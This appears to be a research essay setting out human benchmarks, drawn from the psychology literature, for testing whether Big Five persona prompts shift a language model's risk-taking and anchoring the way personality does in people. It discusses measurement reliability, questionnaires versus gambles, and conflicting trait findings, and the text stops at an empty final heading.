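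Nicholson and colleagues also distinguished people who enjoy risk from people who put up with it. Stimulation seekers want the excitement, goal achievers accept risk to get something else they want, and risk adapters have got used to it. Someone who mortgages a house to start a company might score as high as a skydiver while disliking the uncertainty. Persona prompts describing an ambitious founder and a thrill-seeker could thus produce equally human-like scores for different reasons.

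People may rarely take risks in every domain. Soane and Chmiel (2005), in *Are risk preferences consistent?*, compared people's risk preferences at work, in health and in personal finance. People with consistent preferences were less neurotic, more agreeable and more conscientious than the others, and most were consistently cautious. A correlation with general risk propensity would not be enough to justify a persona that takes more risks everywhere, from poker to unprotected motorcycling.

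Age and sex also correlate with risk-taking about as strongly as the traits do. In the survey by Zhang, Howard and colleagues, being male correlated with risk-taking at 0.14 to 0.27, depending on the questionnaire, and age correlated at −0.10 to −0.24. If an "extraverted" prompt leads a model to portray a young man, part of any increase in risk-taking may come from the character's age and sex rather than from extraversion.

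### How much of the correlation is shared wording?

Trait and risk questionnaires sometimes contain very similar statements. People who answer consistently will then produce a correlation between the two, even if the trait has no wider connection with taking risks. Sensation seeking is an extreme case. Its standard definition includes a willingness to take physical, social, legal and financial risks for new and intense experiences, so a high correlation with risk-taking is partly true by definition.

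The Big Five have a milder version of this problem, and its severity depends on the questionnaire. The NEO PI-R, which Nicholson and colleagues used, includes excitement-seeking as a facet of extraversion, while the BFI-2 does not. A few such items can matter a great deal. Suppose an extraversion scale has twelve items, two of them about seeking excitement. Those two each correlate with a risk questionnaire at 0.40, the other ten each correlate with it at 0.10, and any two items on the scale correlate with each other at 0.25. The full scale would correlate with the risk questionnaire at 0.27, but removing the two excitement items would reduce that to 0.18. (These figures are also invented.)

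The survey by Zhang, Howard and colleagues partly tests whether people match their answers to what they have just said about themselves. People completed the Big Five questionnaire only in the first session. Their trait scores explained 34% of the variance in the GRiPS and 36% in the DOSPERT, which they completed in that session, but 25% and 18% in two other risk questionnaires they completed four weeks later. This drop looks like evidence that people do match their answers.

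But the later questionnaires were different, so their content could explain the drop. The General Risk Question was the only risk measure that people answered in both sessions, and the Big Five explained more of its variance in the second session (27%) than in the first (17%). Answering everything in one sitting therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause. Zhang, Howard and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the Big Five generally explained more of the variance in the longer questionnaires. A single question may contain more noise, or the longer questionnaires may also measure other characteristics covered by the Big Five, such as recklessness or assertiveness.

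Shared wording can't fully explain the link between personality and risk-taking. Joseph and Zhang's results held across different Big Five questionnaires. Responsibility items are about being dependable and don't mention risk. They resemble some DOSPERT items about irresponsible behaviour, but responsibility was also the leading facet for the GRiPS, whose items are about risk in general. McEwan and colleagues compared people by the sports they actually did, and the groups still differed in extraversion and neuroticism. Excitement-seeking items in an extraversion scale would raise skydivers' scores too, but those items at least describe something skydivers do.

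*AI-Assisted Economic Measurement from Survey Instruments* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses language models to measure how much survey items overlap in meaning. In their study of behaviour at work, Zhang, Reeves and Stark converted questionnaire items into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The embeddings of items about work behaviour were highly predictive of how strongly each behaviour correlated with risk propensity. The correlations might follow the wording because people give similar answers to similar sentences, or because behaviours with similar descriptions really occur together.

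If wording alone predicts much of the human pattern, a language model can reproduce that pattern by matching sentences with similar meanings. A model told that it loves excitement will probably agree that taking risks makes life more fun, but that is close to repeating the prompt. It would be a better test to describe the persona as talkative and assertive, without mentioning excitement, and then ask about moving to a distant city or investing in shares.

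### The benchmark for each trait

The table gives the corrected correlations and the range of correlations to expect between uncorrected questionnaire scores, assuming the reliabilities from the survey of 434 adults. The gap is the difference between people one standard deviation above the trait average and people one standard deviation below it. These figures apply only to questionnaires, so choices between gambles need a separate benchmark.

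| Trait | Direction as the trait rises | Corrected correlation | Expected uncorrected correlation | Gap in standard deviations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | More risk-taking | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.21 | 0.36 to 0.41 | High for direction, which also holds in high-risk sport. Excitement-seeking items may inflate the size. |
| Openness | More risk-taking | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.52 | High for general questions about risk and moderate for social and recreational risks. Low for health, safety and ethical risks. |
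| Agreeableness | Less risk-taking | −0.16 | −0.14 to −0.12 | 0.24 to 0.28 | Moderate. The relation may depend on risks that could hurt other people. |
| Conscientiousness | Less risk-taking | −0.12 | −0.10 to −0.09 | 0.18 to 0.21 | Moderate for direction. Responsibility is a better benchmark than the whole trait. |
| Neuroticism | Less risk-taking | −0.13 | −0.11 to −0.10 | 0.19 to 0.22 | Low for the whole trait and moderate for anxiety. Anger and depression go the other way. |

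## Choosing between questionnaires and gambles as the measure of risk

Researchers usually test a language model's attitude to risk with gambles, but the best human evidence on the Big Five comes from questionnaires. This difference matters because people who report taking risks are hardly more likely to take them in gambling tasks. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports an average correlation of only 0.06 between the two kinds of measure among 1,507 people who completed both.

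Questionnaire measures of risk correlate so weakly with choices between gambles that we can infer almost nothing about gambles from questionnaire results. Openness correlates at 0.30 with self-reported risk propensity, but its correlation with choices between gambles could be anywhere from −0.93 to 0.97. So if a model accepts more gambles under a high-openness prompt, that result neither matches nor contradicts the questionnaire benchmark.

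### How three common tasks measure risk-taking

In a price list, people choose repeatedly between one gamble and a rising series of sure amounts. Bessey (2024), in *Religion, personality, or none of them?*, gave college students in California a list with ten rows. In each row they chose between a lottery, which gave a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing, and a sure payment, which rose from $1 in the first row to $10 in the last. Bessey then picked a row at random and paid the students according to their choice in it, so they had a reason to take every row seriously.

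Suppose a student prefers the lottery to $1, $2 and $3, but takes the sure payment from $4 upwards. The lottery is worth between $3 and $4 to her, so $3.50 is a reasonable estimate of her certainty equivalent. She is risk averse, because the lottery pays $5 on average. (Researchers have also elicited certainty equivalents from GPT-4o.)

Economists often convert the certainty equivalent into a coefficient of risk aversion, γ, so that they can compare lists with different prizes. A common assumption is that an amount x has a value proportional to x^(1−γ), for γ below 1. Someone who is risk neutral has a γ of zero, and a positive γ means risk aversion. For a certainty equivalent of y on this list, the formula is

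γ = 1 − ln(0.5) / ln(y/10)

With y at 3.50, γ is about 0.34, though the list only shows that it lies between 0.24 (the value for $4) and 0.42 (the value for $3). Bessey's students made 5.52 safe choices on average. If each student switched only once, their average certainty equivalent was about $5, so the group as a whole was close to risk neutral.

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), a player inflates a balloon on a screen, and each pump adds a small sum to a temporary pot. The player can stop at any time and bank the pot, but loses it if the balloon bursts first. The score is the average number of pumps per balloon over a series of balloons, often 30. Researchers often exclude balloons that burst, because bursting cuts the count short.

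For example, suppose each pump of the balloon adds 5 cents and the burst is equally likely to come at any pump from the 1st to the 128th. A player who plans to stop after 30 pumps has a 77% chance of banking $1.50, which is worth $1.15 on average. Planning to stop after 64 gives a 50% chance of $3.20, which is worth $1.60 on average, and no other plan has a higher average. But players don't know when the balloon is likely to burst, so someone who stops at 30 may dislike risk or may expect an earlier burst. A language model may know the usual rules from published descriptions, in which case its score would mean something different from a person's.

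The Game of Dice Task removes this uncertainty by showing players the odds. *Differential pathways from personality to risk-taking* (2025) uses a version in which players start with 1,000 units of virtual money and bet on 18 throws of a die. They can bet on a single number or on a group of two, three or four numbers. The fewer numbers they bet on, the more they win if the bet is right and lose if it is wrong.

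| Bet | Chance of winning | Amount won or lost | Average result per throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 1/6 | 1,000 | −667 |
| Two numbers | 1/3 | 500 | −167 |
| Three numbers | 1/2 | 200 | 0 |
| Four numbers | 2/3 | 100 | +33 |

Researchers count bets on one or two numbers as risky, but those bets also lose money on average. A language model that calculates the average payoffs and always bets on four numbers will look extremely cautious, even though a risk-neutral player would do the same. A price list distinguishes risk neutrality from risk aversion more clearly, because risk-neutral and risk-averse people switch at different rows.

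### How well the measures agree

Frey and colleagues had adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures. Most were questionnaires about willingness to take risks or reports of how often people took them, for instance by smoking or gambling. Nine came from behavioural tasks, including a price list and the balloon task. A subsample of 109 repeated all the measures six months later.

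*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 358 measures from long-running surveys that tested the same people more than once. The data include 579,114 respondents in 57 samples.

| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation among questionnaires about willingness | 0.20 | 0.41 |
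| Average correlation among reports of frequency | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Average correlation among behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Average correlation between questionnaires about willingness and tasks | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |
| Stability of questionnaires about willingness | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Stability of reports of frequency | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Stability of tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The stability figures are not quite comparable. Frey and colleagues report correlations between two sessions, while Bagaïni and colleagues estimate reliability using a model that separates measurement error from real change over the years. Both studies still found that self-reports were more stable than behaviour, and that tasks agreed poorly with questionnaires.

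The tasks also agree poorly with one another. When Frey and colleagues ranked people by risk-taking on each task, the rankings were almost as inconsistent as random ones. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) examined six of the methods more closely in *The risk elicitation puzzle*. People's level of risk-taking and their rank both changed from one method to the next, and the parameters of fitted choice models were inconsistent too. Both papers use the same dataset, as the University of Basel notes in its summary of the project, so the second is not an independent replication.

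Unreliable tasks don't seem to be the main reason that tasks and self-reports agree so weakly. Correcting the correlation of 0.06 for unreliability, by dividing it by the square root of 0.68 × 0.46, raises it only to about 0.11. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately and still found a clear gap between tasks and self-reports. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, compared with 11.2% for whether both covered the same area of life and 7.5% for whether they were of the same kind.

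A better explanation is that the tasks measure different things. The balloon task involves guessing when the balloon will burst, and the Game of Dice Task rewards arithmetic. In a questionnaire, people can draw on memories of many real situations, which probably makes their answers more consistent. Frey and colleagues also consider whether the payments in typical experiments are too small for people to show their real preferences.

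There is little reason to treat gambles as the true measure of risk preference and questionnaires as a poor substitute. Economists have traditionally distrusted questionnaires because people can claim to be risk-takers without taking any risk. But the general factor that Frey and colleagues extracted from their data was shared by questionnaires and reports of real risky activities, while the tasks contributed little or nothing to it. Scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 over six months. Frey and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis on the related trait of impulsivity, in which people's ratings of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with ratings by others who knew them. The corresponding figure for behavioural tasks was about 0.1.

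### The Big Five and gambles for real money

The few studies that compare Big Five scores with choices in paid gambles contradict one another. Bessey reviews several. In one, both the strength and the sign of the correlations varied across three samples. Another found that conscientious people were more risk averse, while a study of students found no significant correlations.

Rustichini, DeYoung and colleagues studied trainee truck drivers in *Toward the Integration of Personality Theory and Decision Theory in the Explanation* (2012). Neuroticism and cognitive ability together explained the trainees' attitudes to risk, and more neurotic trainees were more risk averse. Personality also predicted credit scores, staying in the job and serious truck accidents. In the 2016 journal version, traits predicted such outcomes at least as well as economic preferences did. A trait that is only weakly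 related to choices between gambles may therefore still affect how people behave.

In Bessey's own data, none of the Big Five traits was related to risk aversion or loss aversion. But this is very weak evidence that no relationship exists. Bessey had only 110 students and included many other variables in the same regression, so the estimates were extremely imprecise. Even the 95% interval for the difference between women and men ran from about six fewer safe choices to six more on a ten-row list.

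*Differential pathways from personality to risk-taking* also had 110 students, at a university in Chengdu. Extraversion correlated at 0.32 with risk-taking in the Game of Dice Task (95% confidence interval roughly 0.14 to 0.48). Openness, the strongest correlate of self-reported risk propensity, was not significantly related to risk-taking in the game. Overconfidence correlated with it more strongly than either trait, at 0.41. To measure overconfidence, the study had students give ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions, and counted them as overconfident if too many answers fell outside. Some of the students who made risky bets may therefore have misjudged their chances.

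One should expect contradictory results from samples of this size. Suppose extraversion correlated at 0.24 with an underlying willingness to gamble, as it does with self-reported risk propensity. If the trait score has a reliability of 0.80 and the task one of 0.25 to 0.46, the observed correlation would be between 0.11 and 0.15. Detecting it reliably would take about 370 to 680 people, and any significant result from only 110 would exaggerate it.

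### The case for a closer link

*Are Economists' Preferences Psychologists' Personality Traits?* (Jagelka, 2023) argues that personality and economic preferences are strongly related but that simple correlations don't show it. In the data, 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school made 55 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery and 48 between an earlier and a later payment, and answered 38 questions about ability and personality. When Jagelka just counted the safe choices and added up the answers to the trait questions, the correlations were close to zero, as in earlier research.

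Jagelka instead models the noise explicitly. The model treats each answer to a trait question as an imperfect measure of an underlying trait and gives more weight to the more informative answers. Each student also has an average level of risk aversion, θ, but the level that applies to a particular choice varies randomly around it with a standard deviation of σ. There is also a probability K that a student picks the option they like less, which economists call a tremble.

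Every pair of lotteries has a threshold, θ*, which is the level of risk aversion at which the two are equally attractive. The chance that a student prefers the riskier lottery is

P = Φ((θ* − θ) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. The chance that the student actually chooses it is P(1 − K) + (1 − P)K.

For example, a student might have a θ of 0.70 and a σ of 0.15, which are close to the median values in the data, and a K of 0.05. If the threshold is 0.85, the student prefers the riskier lottery 84% of the time and chooses it 81% of the time. If the threshold is 1.30, the student almost always prefers the riskier lottery but chooses it only 95% of the time. Changes in θ matter mostly when the lotteries are about equally attractive, while trembles can affect any choice.

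The students' choices show why the model needs both kinds of noise. Some students took a lottery that was certain to pay less than the other one, which no level of risk aversion can explain. As the riskier lottery became more attractive, students also often switched to it and then back again. The data contained 2,779 such reversals, but a simulation without trembles produced only 198.

Ignoring mistakes can also create false correlations. Someone who prefers the riskier lottery in eight out of ten choices can pick the safer one by mistake in eight of them, but the riskier one by mistake in only two, so carelessness makes this person look more cautious than they are. Students with higher cognitive ability seemed less risk averse in the simple counts, but in Jagelka's model they were more risk averse and less prone to mistakes. A persona prompt could likewise seem to change a language model's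 risk preference when it only makes the model's choices more erratic.

To link these measures to personality, Jagelka let θ, σ and K, and their equivalents for patience, depend on sex, cognitive ability and three traits: extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). Extraverted students were less risk averse. Together, cognitive ability and the three traits explained up to 60% of the variation in preferences and in how consistently students chose.

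That 60% is much less impressive as a claim about personality and risk, because it includes variation explained by cognitive ability and is the upper end of a range that also covers patience and mistakes. Conscientiousness had the strongest links overall, but it explained only 7% of the variation in risk aversion, compared with a third of the variation in how heavily students discounted later payments. That 7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 between error-free quantities, which would shrink to between 0.12 and 0.16 in ordinary scores with the reliabilities used above. Part of the disagreement with earlier studies is therefore about whether to report the correlation before or after removing noise.

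The result also depends on the trait measures. The experiment had not included a Big Five questionnaire, so Jagelka picked existing questions that seemed to fit, but found no good ones for openness or agreeableness. In a later validation study, the chosen questions correlated with the BFI-2 at 0.46 for extraversion, 0.63 for conscientiousness and 0.48 for emotional stability among Canadians. The extraversion questions covered excitement-seeking, which makes a relation with risk-taking less surprising.

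The model also assumes that students maximise expected utility, that their risk aversion follows a bell curve, and that any remaining differences between them are unrelated to personality. Jagelka reports similar results with other utility functions. The closer link may come largely from how the model combines the trait questions, or from its other assumptions, rather than from removing noise from the choices. When Jagelka estimated risk aversion separately for each student, the estimates explained almost 90% of the variation in the number of safe choices. Counting safe choices therefore ranks students much as the estimates do, yet the count barely correlates with simple trait scores.

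### Matching the human figure to the model's task

The safest test of a persona's effect on risk-taking is a questionnaire, because the human correlations for questionnaires are reasonably well established. The choice of questionnaire still matters. Shou and Olney (2020), in *Assessing a domain-specific risk-taking construct*, pooled 104 samples and found that the internal consistency of the DOSPERT's subscales ranged from 0.68 for social risks to 0.80 for recreational ones. A tester who needs a figure for another measure can start with the retest correlations and correlations between measures that Bagaïni and colleagues have made public.

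A tester interested in financial decisions still has a good reason to use gambles. VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* recommends a procedure as similar as possible to the decision under study, and ideally at least two procedures. For gambles, the human average is a much better benchmark than any trait correlation. If people given Bessey's list have an average certainty equivalent of about $5, a tester can check whether a model with no persona comes close. The effect of an openness or extraversion prompt has no dependable human counterpart, but a very large effect would still be suspicious. Suppose the number of safe choices has a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure) and a correlation of 0.10 with extraversion. People one standard deviation above and below the mean in extraversion would then differ by 0.4 rows, or 40 cents. A prompt that moves a model's certainty equivalent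 from $3.50 to $6.50 has more than seven times that effect.

Giving a model both a questionnaire and gambles shows whether the two measures agree more closely than they do in people. People who score one standard deviation above the mean on a risk questionnaire differ from people who score one below it by only about 0.12 standard deviations on a typical task, or about 0.2 after correcting for noise. If the same prompt makes a model both describe itself as a risk-taker and accept far more gambles, its self-description and choices are more consistent than people's are.

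| Task given to the model | Human figure to use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire about risk in general | Big Five correlations with self-reported risk propensity | Does not predict choices between gambles |
| Questionnaire about one area of life | Trait correlations for that area, from the same items | Some subscales are less reliable than others |
| Price list | Average certainty equivalent among people given the same list and stakes | No dependable Big Five correlations |
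| Balloon task | Average number of pumps, and the pooled correlations of 0.14 with sensation seeking and 0.10 with impulsivity | Neither is a Big Five trait |
| Game of Dice Task | Correlation of 0.32 with extraversion, provisionally | One study of 110 students, and the risky bets lose money on average |
| Long series of lottery choices | Jagelka's estimates for extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability | Only comparable if the tester fits the same model of noise |

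## Setting the human benchmark for anchoring

Testers can fairly compare a language model's average anchoring with people's, because experiments have consistently found that high anchors raise people's estimates and low anchors lower them. Personality doesn't provide a similar benchmark, because the findings conflict. Some researchers have linked stronger anchoring to high openness and others to low openness, and the results for agreeableness are split in the same way. Two studies of about 1,000 people each found no reliable link between anchoring and any Big Five trait.

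### The standard experiment and the anchoring index

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Then they asked participants to estimate the percentage. The typical estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, as Teovanović (2019) recounts in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*.

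Later experiments usually keep the two questions, but the researchers choose the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first had a calibration group estimate each quantity without an anchor. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's estimates and the high anchor at the 85th, so both numbers were plausible but clearly off-centre. They also proposed a simple score:

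anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. In *Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships between the anchoring effect*, Schindler, Querengässer and colleagues (2021) asked German medical students when Leonardo da Vinci was born. About half of them first judged whether it was before or after 1391, and the others did the same for 1698. The median estimates were 1468 and 1620, so the index is 152/307, or 0.50.

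The students answered three other questions as well. The last column of the table follows from the published means and standard deviations.

| Question | Anchors | Median estimates | Anchoring index | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of da Vinci's birth | 1391 and 1698 | 1468 and 1620 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Year Einstein emigrated to the United States | 1905 and 1939 | 1920 and 1930 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
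| Gandhi's age at death | 64 and 79 | 70 and 81 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Annual rainfall in the Sahara (mm) | 45 and 90 | 50 and 75 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The rainfall question has the second-highest index but the lowest d, which is low because the students' guesses varied very widely. The index is usually the better choice for a language model. A model may give nearly the same answer every time it gets the same question, so the standard deviation of its answers would be tiny, and dividing by it to get d would make even a trivial shift look huge.

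### How large the average effect is

Schley and Weingarten (2026), in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of them from comparisons between high and low anchors. They estimated an average Hedges' g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size. At that size, a random person who saw the high anchor gives a higher estimate than a random person who saw the low one about 72% of the time. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect was still large after they adjusted for it.

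However, 0.825 is a poor target for any particular test, because about 94% of the variation between the pooled results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor just happened to be in view, when it came from a different dimension (such as a weight before a question about length) or when it was random. It was also smaller when participants had incentives or received help in resisting the anchor.

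Some of those comparisons may mislead, because experiments with incentives differ from those without in many other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes a preregistered study of 1,968 people that deliberately varied such conditions. In that study, incentives made little or no difference to the anchoring effect. Help in resisting anchors weakened it, while more extreme anchors and a distracting mental task strengthened it.

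The size of the anchoring effect also depends on the comparison group. *Anchoring effect in legal decision-making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) found that, for legal decisions such as sentences and damages, the average d was 0.58 in studies with an unanchored control group and 0.91 in studies without one. Comparing high with low anchors would be expected to give the larger figure, because the two shift decisions in opposite directions. A tester who compares an anchored model with an unanchored one should use 0.58.

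Anchoring is less reliable when people state how much they would pay for something. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) contrasts robust results for classic estimation questions with inconsistent results for preferences. Pooled studies of willingness to pay suggest a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments reported. The da Vinci result is therefore not a suitable benchmark for how far an anchor should move a model's valuation of a bottle of wine.

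Even among questions with a correct answer, the effect varies a lot. In *Does anything predict anchoring bias?* (Welsh, 2021), 301 people estimated how many circles were on a screen, after anchors set at 50% and 150% of the true number. The high anchors raised estimates by 18% of the true number relative to the low ones. The anchors were 100% of the true number apart, which gives an index of 0.18. This is well below all four of the medical students' results, perhaps because people could also judge the number by looking at the circles.

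### Contradictory findings about traits

McElroy and Dowd (2007), in *Susceptibility to anchoring effects*, expected open people to be more susceptible to anchoring because they are more willing to take in outside information. They asked 197 students whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than either 200 or 20,000 miles, and then how long it is. The average estimates after the two anchors differed by 9,323 miles among the more open students and by 5,504 miles among the less open ones. The other four Big Five traits made no significant difference.

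Their second experiment is weaker evidence for an effect of openness than it looks, because it found hardly any anchoring overall. Another 200 students estimated the percentage of African nations in the United Nations after an anchor of 25 or 85. The more open students gave estimates 10 points higher after the high anchor than after the low one, but the less open students gave estimates 12 points lower, the opposite of an anchoring effect. Across all the students, anchors 60 points apart moved the average estimate by only about 3 points.

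Students high in openness might also guess higher on such questions regardless of the anchor. McElroy and Dowd asked other students for estimates without an anchor and found no significant correlation between openness and the estimates. But each check involved only about 35 people, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Both experiments also measured openness with just two questionnaire items.

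Eroglu and Croxton (2010) studied how people adjust forecasts at work. They linked stronger anchoring to high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low extraversion. Welsh notes that they failed to reproduce the openness result. Adrian Furnham and colleagues gave 172 people four anchoring tasks. According to Schindler and colleagues, extraversion was related to anchoring on only one of the four, where less extraverted people anchored more.

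Caputo (2014), in *Relevant information, personality traits and anchoring effect*, recruited 117 managers, professionals and academics through LinkedIn. They wrote a 1 followed by the last three digits of their phone number, judged whether the Taj Mahal was completed before or after that year, and then estimated the year. Roughly half had first read a short text containing the correct answer. More agreeable people were less anchored (r = −0.21), and so were more open people (r = −0.19). Neither relation was significant in a regression that included all five traits and whether people had read the text. (Later papers don't always report these directions correctly.)

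Caputo's index is a problem because it depends largely on how close a person's estimate is to their anchor. Someone who would have guessed 1650 regardless of the anchor looks strongly anchored if their phone number ends in 648 and hardly anchored if it ends in 102. In addition, people who had read the correct answer showed no significant anchoring effect for personality to influence.

| Trait | Stronger anchoring in people high in the trait | Weaker anchoring in people high in the trait |
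|---|---|---|
| Openness | McElroy and Dowd | Caputo |
| Conscientiousness | Eroglu and Croxton | None |
| Extraversion | None | Eroglu and Croxton; Furnham and colleagues, on one task of four |
| Agreeableness | Eroglu and Croxton | Caputo |
| Neuroticism | None | None |

Almost any of these results can be given a plausible explanation. Conscientious people may think harder about the question and so find more reasons why the anchor could be right. Agreeable people may treat the anchor as a suggestion and take it more seriously. Caputo predicted stronger anchoring in agreeable and open people for reasons like these, but found the reverse. So if a link between a persona and anchoring seems plausible, that is very weak evidence that the link exists in people.

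### A test with about 1,000 students

Schindler and colleagues recruited 1,044 students at the University of Münster and analysed 992 of them. The students completed a 30-item Big Five questionnaire and then answered the four questions in the first table, two with high anchors and two with low ones. Random assignment determined which questions had the high anchors. Each student's susceptibility score was the difference between their high-anchor and low-anchor estimates, which were first converted to standard deviations so that years and millimetres were comparable.

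A non-significant result can't show that a relation is absent, so Schindler and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Here, one hypothesis was that the correlation is exactly zero, and the other was that it is nonzero, with a range of possible sizes. For extraversion, the data were 24.5 times as probable under a zero correlation as under the alternative.

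| Trait | Correlation with susceptibility score | Bayes factor in favour of no relation |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.007 | 24.5 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.015 | 22.4 |
| Neuroticism | 0.036 | 13.4 |
| Agreeableness | 0.039 | 12.0 |
| Openness | −0.067 | 2.7 |

A Bayes factor of 24.5 means odds of 24.5 to 1 against a relation only if one thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand. Someone who did should now be 96% confident that extraversion is unrelated to the score. Someone who thought a relation four times as likely as none should be 86% confident. For openness, starting from even odds leads to only 73% confidence.

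The openness result depends on the method used. With 992 people, a correlation of 0.067 in either direction is just significant by the usual test (p ≈ 0.035). The Bayes factor still slightly favours no relation, because the alternative hypothesis included much larger correlations and so fits such a small one poorly. For the same reason, these Bayes factors are strong evidence against sizeable correlations but much weaker evidence against tiny ones. The 95% confidence intervals exclude correlations with the scores larger than about 0.13.

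Schindler and colleagues also ranked students by how far their estimates were from the anchors. When they averaged this score over the four questions, the evidence favoured no relation with any of the five traits, with Bayes factors between about 10 and 24. But when they ran ordinary significance tests on single questions, they reproduced several of the earlier findings. Conscientious students were more anchored on Saharan rainfall but less anchored on Gandhi's age, so a researcher who asked only one of these questions could have published a relation in either direction, depending on the question.

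Two other studies with better personality questionnaires also found no significant relation between personality and anchoring after correcting for multiple tests. One was an online study of 1,000 people by Cheek and Norem, which Schindler and colleagues describe. It used six anchoring questions, and the correlation with conscientiousness was 0.09. In the other, by Welsh, the five correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.08 and none was significant. Four of the 30 facets were significantly related to anchoring before the correction, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none was afterwards.

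### Why individual scores are so unreliable

Anchoring scores distinguish poorly between people, which makes the contradictions easier to understand. Röseler and colleagues combined 41 studies with 9,825 participants from a collection of more than 50,000 anchored estimates and calculated four common scores. The table shows how each score works for estimates of the height of the Zugspitze, a German mountain of 2,962 m, after a high anchor of 5,332 m.

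| Score | Calculation | Estimate of 4,000 m | Estimate of 6,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Estimate minus anchor | −1,332 | 668 |
| Absolute adjustment | The same, ignoring the sign | 1,332 | 668 |
| 0–1 score | Adjustment divided by (true value minus anchor) | 0.56 | −0.28 |
| Restricted 0–1 score | The same, but cut off at 0 and 1 | 0.56 | 0 |

On the last two scores, 0 means the person repeated the anchor and 1 means they gave the true value, so lower scores indicate more anchoring. None of the four scores worked well. The correlation between people's scores on different questions averaged about 0.13 and was above 0.3 in only 33 of 146 cases.

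Most of those better cases had another flaw. Suppose every anchor in a study is too high, and one participant tends to give large numbers. Their estimates will repeatedly be close to the anchors, so they will look consistently susceptible even if they ignored the anchors. Röseler and colleagues found that scores with high reliability usually tracked the size of people's estimates in this way. In the most extreme case, the correlation between questions was 0.93, but the participants had priced three hotels at once after seeing a single anchor.

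If 0.13 reflected real susceptibility, asking more questions would solve the problem, since 17 questions would give a reliability of about 0.7. Weber and Röseler (2025) tried roughly this in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*. They wrote questions on very different subjects, from the weight of a polar bear to the sugar in a bottle of cola, and gave each participant both high and low anchors. They analysed 17 questions answered by 78 people.

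Anchoring was significant on 14 of the 17 questions, with d between 0.60 and 1.67, although Weber and Röseler had explained the effect to the participants and asked them to resist it. Yet the restricted 0–1 score had a reliability of only 0.15. The reliability estimates for the other three scores were negative, so Weber and Röseler set them to zero.

A sample of 78 people is too small to estimate these reliabilities precisely, and the variety of the questions may have lowered them. Most people know roughly how tall German women are, which limits how far an anchor can move their estimates. But few know that Russia and the United States are only 4 km apart at the closest point, and many guessed thousands of kilometres after anchors of 2 or 7 km. Still, a general susceptibility to anchors should show up across different subjects, and Weber and Röseler consider it possible that no such stable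 trait exists.

Low reliability also limits what the null results can show. If Schindler and colleagues' four questions were as consistent as the average in the meta-analysis, their combined score would have a reliability of about 0.37. After correction for measurement error, the study would then exclude a true correlation with extraversion above roughly 0.14. If the reliability were 0.05, it could exclude only correlations above 0.37.

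### More reliable scores from a different procedure

Teovanović got much steadier scores by asking every question twice. First, 236 students answered 24 general-knowledge questions without anchors. A computer then set an anchor for each answer, 20% to 80% above or below it, and the students answered again. For example, a student who first guessed that Agatha Christie wrote 50 novels had to say whether the number was higher or lower than 70. If the student then changed the answer to 60, the score was 20%, because the answer had risen by 20%, half of the way to the anchor.

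On average, students moved their answers by 21.4% of the original estimate. The anchors were 50% away on average, so this is a little over two fifths of the distance to the anchor. The susceptibility scores had a reliability of 0.71 because there were 24 questions. The individual questions were no more consistent with one another than those in other studies, with an average correlation of 0.11.

Openness correlated with susceptibility at 0.24, and no other trait had a significant correlation. Together, the five traits and three tests of ability and reasoning explained about 5% of the variance. The openness result is the best evidence for any trait, because the score was reliable and the direction matches McElroy and Dowd's. However, it comes from one sample of students, more than 90% of them women.

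The link with openness may also reflect something other than anchoring. In this procedure, unlike in a standard experiment, people answer before they see the anchor and can then revise their answer. Röseler and colleagues argue that this measures how people weigh advice against their own opinion. The first answer acts as a second anchor, and someone who refuses to change it scores zero, however strongly the anchor would have influenced them had they seen it first. The link may therefore only show that open people are more willing to revise an answer.

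The Münster results also make it doubtful that the finding extends to standard anchoring. Corrected for measurement error, Teovanović's correlation is about 0.34. With the reliability of 0.37 assumed above, Schindler and colleagues should have observed a correlation of about 0.18, but they observed −0.067. Either their scores were even less reliable than assumed, or the two procedures measure different things.

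### What a tester can use

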